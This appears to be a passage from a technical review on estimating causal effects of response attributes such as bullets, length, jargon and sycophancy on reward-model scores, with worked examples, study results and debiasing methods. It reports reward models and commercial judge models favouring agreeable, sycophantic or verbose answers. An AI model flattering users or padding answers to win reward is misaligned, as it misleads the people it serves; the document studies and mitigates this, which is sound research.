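To estimate the isolated effect, Lin and colleagues divide a text into focal language, the attribute whose effect they want, and non-focal language, which is everything else. Since nobody can list everything else in a text, they approximate it with a representation $\tilde V$, such as counts of words in certain categories or an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Their estimator of the ATE is

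$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[\hat m(1,\tilde V_i) - \hat m(0,\tilde V_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\gamma_i\,\big(R_i - \hat m(W_i,\tilde V_i)\big),$$

where $\hat\gamma_i$ is $1/\hat g(\tilde V_i)$ for a response with the attribute and $-1/(1-\hat g(\tilde V_i))$ for one without. It is doubly robust, which means that it is right on average if either the predicted scores or the weights are right.

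The bullet points show how this works. Suppose that the auditor's prediction model is poor and ignores the kind of response. It predicts 2.5 for every response with bullets and 1.2 for every one without, so the first sum gives the naive difference, 1.30. The weights are correct, however:

| Responses | Number | Actual score | Predicted score | Weight | Number × error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
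| Technical, with bullets | 40 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | +25 |
| Casual, with bullets | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | −100 |
| Technical, without | 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −5 | −40 |
| Casual, without | 40 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.25 | +10 |

The last column adds up to −105, or −1.05 per response, which gives $1.30 - 1.05 = 0.25$, the true ATE. The estimate relies most on the ten casual responses with bullets, because they represent all 50 casual responses. If only one casual response had bullets, its weight would be 50 and the estimate would depend heavily on that one text.

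### What the representation leaves out

A short list of word categories omits a lot, so the estimate may still contain confounding. A detailed embedding omits less, but it can reveal whether the attribute is present, which pushes $\hat g$ towards 0 or 1 and makes some weights enormous. Lin and colleagues measure both problems:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - m(W,\tilde V))^2\big], \qquad \nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^2\big].$$

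Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, measures how badly the representation predicts the scores, so a smaller value is better. The overlap measure $\nu^2$ grows with the weights. The bias from omitted features is at most $\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y C_D$. Here $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in scores that the omitted features would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which including them would increase $\nu^2$. The bias could therefore reverse the sign of the estimate only if $C_Y C_D$ exceeds the robustness value, $|\hat\tau|/(\sigma\nu)$.

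In the bullet-point example, $\nu^2 = 1/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 6.25$, so $\nu = 2.5$. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses of the same kind and format. The robustness value is then $0.25/(0.5 \times 2.5) = 0.2$. An omitted feature that explained 20% of the remaining variation in scores and raised $\nu^2$ by 20% would be just enough to put the sign in doubt. For comparison, the auditor can leave out a known feature, such as the number of headings, and calculate its $C_Y$ and $C_D$.

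Lin and colleagues tested the measures on Amazon reviews with simulated counts of "helpful" votes that depended on ten word categories. They took one category at a time as the attribute and adjusted for between two and nine of the others. The estimates generally came closer to the truth as they adjusted for more categories, though for some attributes only after the fifth category. Predictions also improved, overlap got worse, and the robustness value usually rose.

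When the votes depended on the categories in a more complicated way, adding more categories could make the estimate less accurate. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed level up to six categories, then dropped sharply just as the estimate began to move away from the true value. Adding the last category made overlap much worse.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on real data using the Reddit posts about weight-loss drugs, about 5,000 in all. Dhawan and Cotta (2024), in *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, had extracted from them which drug each writer took and whether the writer lost more than 5% of their body weight. Lin and colleagues tried eleven representations, and every 95% interval included both the clinical trial's effect and zero, so the test didn't show that the method could detect the effect. The test was more informative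 about the representations, because compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers each moved their estimates from outside the trial's own confidence interval to inside it.

An auditor can score far more than 5,000 responses, which would narrow the intervals but not reduce the bias from omitted features.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, try to avoid the trade-off by removing the attribute from the embedding. They measure how strongly each text shows the attribute and subtract the part of the embedding that this strength predicts. In simulations, adjusting for the remainder gave better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. They designed the method for experiments that randomly assign generated texts to readers. In a collection of existing responses, bullets may be more common in technical responses, so subtracting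 what the bullets predict could also remove the topic information that the adjustment needs.

### What each method holds fixed

A rewrite changes the attribute of one response and keeps its content. Adjustment compares different responses with similar content and averages the differences in reward over the content that occurs in the corpus. The two methods estimate the same ATE if the rewriter changes only the attribute, $\tilde V$ contains every relevant feature, and both average over the same responses. Even then, only rewriting estimates the effect for an individual response.

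Estimates from adjustment and from a rewriting audit can differ without either being wrong. Adjustment measures the effect of bullets as the writers in the corpus used them, while a rewriting audit measures the effect of the bullets that GPT-4o adds. If the human writers mostly used bullets for lists of steps and GPT-4o puts them everywhere, a reward model may respond differently to the two uses.

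For length, a rewrite instruction can specify whether the auditor wants the effect of adding words alone or of adding facts as well. An embedding probably captures the number of facts in a response only roughly, so adjusting for it would give an estimate between those two effects.

Rewriting and adjustment also handle rare combinations of attribute and content differently. A rewriter can add bullet points to a condolence message, and the reward model will score the result, although hardly anyone would write it. If no condolence message in the corpus has bullets, adjustment must either extrapolate their effect from other kinds of response or exclude condolence messages, which changes the population the estimate applies to.

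Rewriting risks artifacts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024), which proposes a method based on rewriting, notes that any bias in the rewriter would carry over into the estimate. Auditors can often spot artifacts by comparing a response with its rewrite. Adjustment risks omitted features and poor overlap, and auditors have no such pair of texts to reveal an omission. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, agreement between them is better evidence than a precise result from either one.

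### Adjustment and rewriting on the same model

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on models that predict ratings. Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food or the service, changed and the rest stayed the same, which produced 15,089 texts including the originals. The reference effect was the change in a model's output between a review and its edited version.

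Abraham and colleagues compared several ways of estimating these effects without the edits, using a version of the language model BERT trained to predict star ratings. The naive difference did worse than a regression that adjusts for the other aspects. A simple form of matching did best, ahead of several more elaborate methods. It replaces the edited review with a real review with the same combination of good and bad aspects.

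Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, added language-model rewrites to the comparison. They tested five models that predict star ratings and measured how far each estimated change in the predicted ratings was from the change that the human edit produced. The table gives the average errors over the five models, 24 kinds of change and three measures of distance.

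| Source of the other version | Error with one version | Error with ten versions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review, matched with a representation trained for the purpose | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same combination of aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
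| Random real review with the desired aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Real review, matched on the predicted probability of the desired aspect | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Rewrites had little more than half the error of the best matching method. Matching on the predicted probability did worse than picking at random, probably because of the apparent overlap violation. A model given the whole review can accurately predict whether the service was good, so its predicted probability carries little information about the food or the noise.

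The matching methods had only about 730 reviews to choose from. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that pool, the best matching method's error fell to 0.09, lower than any rewriter's. The method could therefore find a good counterpart when one was available, but the original pool rarely contained one. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, though speed matters less for an audit that can reuse its rewrites.

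This comparison favours rewriting in two ways. It measures error on individual reviews, whereas an audit usually estimates an average, in which some of the matching errors would cancel. The human editors also had nearly the same task as the rewriters, to change one aspect and leave the rest alone. Agreement with their edits therefore shows that a rewriter can imitate careful human editing, but not that either has isolated the attribute. In a second test, on tweets about political topics, GPT-4 wrote the reference versions. ChatGPT's rewrites again had a lower average error than the best matching method (0.39 against 0.59), but ChatGPT and GPT-4 may share artifacts.

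In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid human edits because they consider them an imperfect stand-in for the true counterfactual. They write down a causal model of how a text is produced, for example how a job applicant's characteristics influence one another and the CV. To get a counterfactual, they change one characteristic, update everything that depends on it, and have a language model write the new text from the same template and persona. They tested rewriting, matching and other methods on five models, with texts about diseases, job applications and workplace violence. Matching with representations from a model trained on the same dataset did best overall, though they still see a lot of room for improvement.

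The ranking may have reversed partly because the benchmarks treat different effects as true. In *LIBERTy*, changing one characteristic also changes whatever depends on it, whereas a rewriter told to change one characteristic may leave the dependent ones unchanged. None of these comparisons used a reward model, so the error rates may not carry over to scores for chat responses.

An auditor can also combine rewriting with adjustment. Feldman and colleagues generate versions of a text by steering a language model, which means adjusting its internal activations. They expect steering to change other features too, so they adjust for the remaining differences between the versions. An auditor could similarly measure what the rewriter changed by accident, such as the number of typos or headings, and include those measurements in $\tilde V$. The texts would still overlap well because the auditor can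 produce both versions of every response, and the adjustment would need to account only for the rewriter's side effects.

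## Which effect answers which question about a reward model?

Rewriting and adjustment can each estimate an ATE, an ATT or an ATU, and which one an auditor should estimate depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a developer plans to train a chat model against the reward model from the bullet-point example, which adds 1.0 to a technical response for having bullets and subtracts 0.5 from a casual response for having them. The chat model gets technical and casual prompts equally often, and it uses bullets in 50% of its technical answers and 5% of its casual ones.

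| Question | Effect to estimate | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Would the average reward rise if the chat model put bullets in every answer that lacks them? | ATU over its own responses | +0.02 |
| Would the average reward fall if it took bullets out of the answers that have them? | ATT over its own responses | +0.86 |
| Would a slightly stronger tendency to use bullets raise the reward? | Effect weighted towards prompts where it sometimes uses bullets and sometimes doesn't | +0.76 |
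| Does this reward model favour bullets more than another one does? | The same effect for both, over the same responses | ATE of +0.25, against +0.10 for a model that adds 0.1 everywhere |
| Is the preference for bullets a bias? | The reward model's effect minus people's effect, on the same pairs | Requires human ratings |

The developer has to estimate the ATU and ATT on the chat model's own responses, because training will change those responses. The same reward model had an ATU of −0.20 on the earlier collection, where 80% of the technical responses already had bullets. The developer would have wrongly concluded from that figure that adding bullets lowers the reward for this chat model's responses.

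### The pressure at the start of training

The ATU applies to a chat model that suddenly starts using bullets in every response. But training changes the model in small steps, and a small step has a different effect on the reward. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the chat model's response to prompt $x$ has the attribute, and let $\tau(x)$ be the attribute's effect on the reward for that prompt. If the rest of the response stays the same, the expected reward for $x$ is a constant plus $p(x)\tau(x)$.

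A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, so a training step acts most directly on the log-odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The probability changes with the log-odds at the rate $dp/d\ell = p(1-p)$. Suppose that a step raises the log-odds of the attribute by the same small amount $\delta$ for every prompt. The expected reward then rises by about

$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\,\tau(X)\big].$$

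Dividing by $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ turns this into a weighted average of the effects. For the bullet points it is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1.0 + 0.0475 \times (-0.5)}{0.25 + 0.0475} = +0.76.$$

Technical prompts get about five times the weight of casual ones because the chat model is about as likely to use bullets as not in technical answers but almost never uses them in casual ones. The same training step therefore changes its use of bullets a lot in technical answers and very little in casual ones. The ATE weights both kinds of prompt equally, so its value of +0.25 understates the initial pressure towards bullets.

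These are the weights of the overlap effect (ATO), with $p$ in place of $g$. They appear here for a different reason. Training can only reinforce a choice that the model sometimes makes and sometimes doesn't. If the chat model never uses bullets, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the pressure is also zero, however much the reward model favours them.

The weights also affect comparisons between reward models. If a chat model uses bullets in 90% of technical answers and 50% of casual ones, the pressure from the first reward model is −0.10, while the pressure from a reward model that adds 0.1 everywhere is still +0.10. The first reward model would push this chat model away from bullets even though it has the larger ATE.

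An auditor can estimate the weights with little work by sampling eight responses to each prompt and computing the share $\hat p$ that have the attribute. The estimated weight $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is on average an eighth too small, but this proportional error is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the weighted average. If all eight responses to a prompt have the attribute, or none do, the prompt gets zero weight and the auditor can skip rewriting its responses.

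### What the calculation leaves out

Developers usually penalise a chat model for drifting from its starting point. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At the start the divergence is zero and so is its slope, so the penalty doesn't alter the first step. It does determine where training stops. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and nothing but the attribute can change, training for prompt $x$ maximises

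$$p\,\tau(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ell = \ell_0 + \frac{\tau(x)}{\beta},$$

where $p_0$ and $\ell_0$ are the starting probability and log-odds. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of technical answers with bullets rises from 50% to 88%, and the share of casual ones falls from 5% to about 2%. A chat model that can adapt to each kind of prompt therefore ends up where the conditional effects send it, and no single average predicts that. The weighted average is still useful for the overall change when the penalty is strong. To a first approximation, the share of all responses with bullets changes by $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)\tau]/\beta$.

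The assumption that the rest of the response stays fixed matters more. Training reinforces whole responses, so an attribute can spread because of what accompanies it. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\varepsilon R}$ and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For small $\varepsilon$, the share of responses to $x$ that have the attribute changes at the rate

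$$\mathrm{Cov}(W, R \mid x) = p(x)(1-p(x))\Big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1, x] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0, x]\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the naive, confounded difference among responses to one prompt. If a reward model gives whimsical answers high scores and ignores the word "goblin", whimsical answers will become more common, and the word will spread with them. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words couldn't isolate the effect of the word, but it was close to the right quantity for predicting whether the word would spread.

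The developer next has to decide what to correct, and that depends on the causal effect. If the reward model favors whimsy and not the word "goblin" itself, trying to remove a reward for the word would leave the reward for whimsy in place, and goblins would keep appearing. A large within-prompt difference with a small rewriting effect therefore means the developer should look for the companion feature.

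### People as the baseline

A preference for bullets in technical answers is not a fault in a reward model if readers share it. An auditor can call an effect a bias only after comparing it with the corresponding effect for people, measured on the same pairs of texts and in the same unit. People don't give scores in reward points, so the natural unit is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute is preferred.

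Bharadwaj and colleagues collected this baseline for five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contain an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research. Reward models and people then compared the same pairs of double rewrites, one with more of the attribute and one with less.

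Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. For four of the attributes, they were paid participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise, which makes the baseline for vagueness less independent. Discarding ties and split votes left between 85 and 98 pairs per attribute. The table gives the paper's reported shares for three attributes, averaged over the four reward models.

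| Version with more … | Won with reward models | Won with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 0 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | +26.4 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | +26.6 points |

People and the reward models both chose the structured version about nine times out of ten, so the models' strong preference for structure does not indicate a bias relative to people. People turned down the jargon-heavy version far more often than the reward models did, which indicates a bias towards jargon that the models' shares alone would not suggest. With about 90 pairs per attribute, the differences between the models and people for length and jargon have standard errors of around seven points, so both are clearly above zero but imprecise.

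The answer also depends on the kind of model. On the sycophancy pairs, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models' choice differed from the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. This rate is harder to interpret than the difference in shares, because two judges who choose independently will often disagree if each is close to evenly split. For jargon, independent choices with the shares in the table would disagree on 49% of pairs, and the observed rate was above 50%. For structure, they would disagree on only 19%, and the observed rate was 12.6%. Disagreement about structure is therefore low mostly because both sides nearly always choose the structured version.

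Noise in the human votes adds to the disagreement. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so all three people agreed on only about one length pair in six. Random voting errors pull the human share towards 50%, so the measured 33.7% may understate the typical reader's preference for the shorter version.

The length result applies to answers that were already long. GPT-4o wrote the original answers under an instruction to be as helpful as possible, and the study then lengthened them. Readers who dislike extra words in a full answer may welcome them in a terse one, so starting from shorter answers could give a smaller bias or none. The structure result is also open to question, because the paper's appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreeable language. This is probably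 a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, it was not asked to make the comparison version less structured.

The training data provide a second human baseline, which differs from the first. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to this figure than to the raters' 20.9%. Jargon in ordinary responses probably accompanies expertise, while the rewrites added it to answers that were already adequate. The reward models may have learned the natural effect of jargon from their data, while the raters judged something closer to the isolated effect.

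### Training an effect away

In the same study, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by fine-tuning the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per attribute. They made most of these examples by taking training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. After fine-tuning, the share won by the version with more of the attribute fell by 25.8 percentage points for jargon, to about 22%, almost the human figure. For length it fell by 15.2 points to about 45%, still above the human 34%. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

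For structure, the share fell by 10 points to about 80%, although people had agreed with the reward models beforehand. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The confidence interval for that increase includes zero, but an increase is what one would expect from correcting an effect that wasn't a bias. The training data always attaches the attribute to the worse response, so it can't distinguish a bias from an effect that isn't one. A developer therefore needs the human baseline before deciding which effects to train away.

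*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) measured how often length reverses a choice. Kim, Oh and Lee took about 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten the responses while keeping the meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the altered versions reversed a reference model's ranking, which happened for 47.43% of pairs.

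Because small leads are easier to reverse than large ones, the share of reversals depends on the size of the leads as well as on length, so it isn't an average effect. It also covers only pairs in which the longer response had won. Each comparison is between an original and a single rewrite, so rewrite artifacts may account for some of the reversals.

The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on the pairs that had flipped, together with pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. They tested the models on Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched people's preferences on 24.9% of these pairs, and the fully fine-tuned version matched them on 49.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the training seems to have removed the preference for length without replacing it with a judgement of quality. On the four categories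 of RewardBench, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was between 49.1% and 52.9%. The paper describes this as more balanced than the original model's 33.4% to 71.8%, but random guessing would also give accuracies near 50%.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a training method that doesn't need a list of biases. The researchers use a language model to identify the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse on one of them. They train the reward model on these pairs so that it responds to the wanted qualities. To make it ignore everything else, they also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so any remaining difference in score must come from style.

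The headline results, accuracy gains on RewardBench of up to 5.3% on average and 12.4% on safety, are not effects of particular attributes. The tie labels push the effect of style towards zero when the answers don't address the question, but they don't require it to be zero when the answers do. The quality rewrites can also change other attributes. In a published example about the causes of global warming, the more accurate version also adds an explanation, so the pair rewards elaboration along with accuracy. A separate rewrite for conciseness works against elaboration.

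### Editing an effect out

Two methods from 2026 change a trained reward model directly. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they replace the activity of these neurons with a typical value. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, they estimate

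$$R(y_1, m^*) - R(y_2, m^*),$$

where $m^*$ is the fixed activity. This is a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment with an intermediate variable held constant. The treatment here is the whole response, $y_1$ instead of $y_2$, and not any single attribute. The difference is free of the five cues only if those neurons carry all the information about them.

For the reward model FsfairX, fixing the selected neurons evidently didn't reduce the difference in accuracy by answer length. On RewardBench, the model picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. With the neurons fixed, the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. The search for the best settings had selected only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons.

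Liu and colleagues edit the last layer of the reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. For each of seven attributes, they find the direction in that representation that varies with the attribute and reduce the weight the last layer gives it. They choose the strength of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. They choose the edits for each dataset partly by the association between attributes and scores, so if a dataset's longer answers are also better, the method may correct for length when the reward model is rewarding quality.

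Reported accuracy on three benchmarks that contain superficial cues rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged over five reward models. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting.

A test that uses only pairs where the better answer is shorter can't detect an overcorrection, because a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The pairs that Kim and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena have the same problem. Shinoda and colleagues applied an earlier correction, which subtracts the part of each score that a regression predicts from length, to the reward model FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on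 the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The main results from Liu and colleagues use only the hard pairs of RM-Bench, so they could miss a loss on the easy pairs, although their limit on lost accuracy makes such an extreme trade unlikely.

### From the score to the trained model

Reber and colleagues write that their method measures an attribute's effect on the reward model "without reference to the downstream task". They add that it isn't clear how this effect translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on the scores. The debiasing studies offer indirect tests, because researchers in several of them also trained language models.

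The cleanest test is a baseline from Shinoda and colleagues, a penalty that subtracts one point per 1,000 characters. Its effect per character on the scores is known exactly and is the same for every response. The researchers used a reward model to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the two chat models that wrote the answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The table lists the length of the trained models' answers and the gap in accuracy between RewardBench pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

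| Reward model | Accuracy gap (points) | Answer length, Llama | Answer length, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| FsfairX | 17.2 | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 8.3 | 1,881 | 1,611 |
| FsfairX, regression on length | 7.5 | 1,929 | 1,522 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 17.2 | 2,345 | 1,923 |
| GRM | 0.6 | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| GRM, length penalty | −2.9 | 1,571 | 1,400 |
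| GRM, regression on length | 2.3 | 2,119 | 1,659 |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 0.8 | 2,201 | 1,739 |

The penalty, a known change in the effect of length, shortened answers by 17% to 28% across all four combinations of reward model and chat model, as expected. Fixing the neurons in FsfairX left the accuracy gap unchanged and barely affected answer length.

The accuracy gap is a poor predictor of how much different reward models will lengthen answers in training. GRM's gap is close to zero, yet training with GRM made Llama's answers 11% longer and Gemma's 18% longer. RewardBench consists of other models' answers, so a gap measured there may be weak evidence about the effect of length in the answers that Llama and Gemma write. The covariance formula suggests another reason. If a chat model's longer answers tend to be more complete, training it with a reward model that favors completeness will make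 its answers longer, even if length itself has no effect on the reward.

With FsfairX and Llama, the length penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.8% to 44.0% but lowered the unadjusted win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. The judge was a language model, so the drop may reflect the judge's bias or a real loss of useful content in the shorter answers.

Liu and colleagues trained two small chat models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The original version chose the longer answer in about 80% of the Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the trained models' answers.

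| Chat model | Reward model used | Words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

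The direction of the effect again fits, since training with the original reward model lengthened both chat models' answers and training with the edited one mostly didn't. With the same original reward model and training method, Qwen's answers gained 21% more words and Llama's gained 6%. An average effect over a fixed benchmark would have predicted the same pressure toward longer answers for both. The pressure formula allows for the difference because it depends on how often each chat model already writes long answers to each prompt.

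The results from Kim and colleagues fit less well. They trained a chat model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model that had agreed with people on only 24.9% of the pairs where the shorter answer was better. Training with it should lengthen answers, but their average length fell from 2,061 to 2,048. The starting model may already have been writing long answers to nearly every prompt, which would make $p(1-p)$ small and leave little to reinforce.

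Training against the corrected reward model cut the average length to 1,118, and the length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Training against a length-neutral reward model probably wouldn't halve the average length. The corrected model may penalise length in the chat model's own responses, or something that accompanies length, such as repetition. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs can't show which, because other models wrote those answers. Rewriting a sample of the chat model's starting responses to be longer and shorter, and scoring them with both reward models, would measure how length affects reward for the responses that training acted on.
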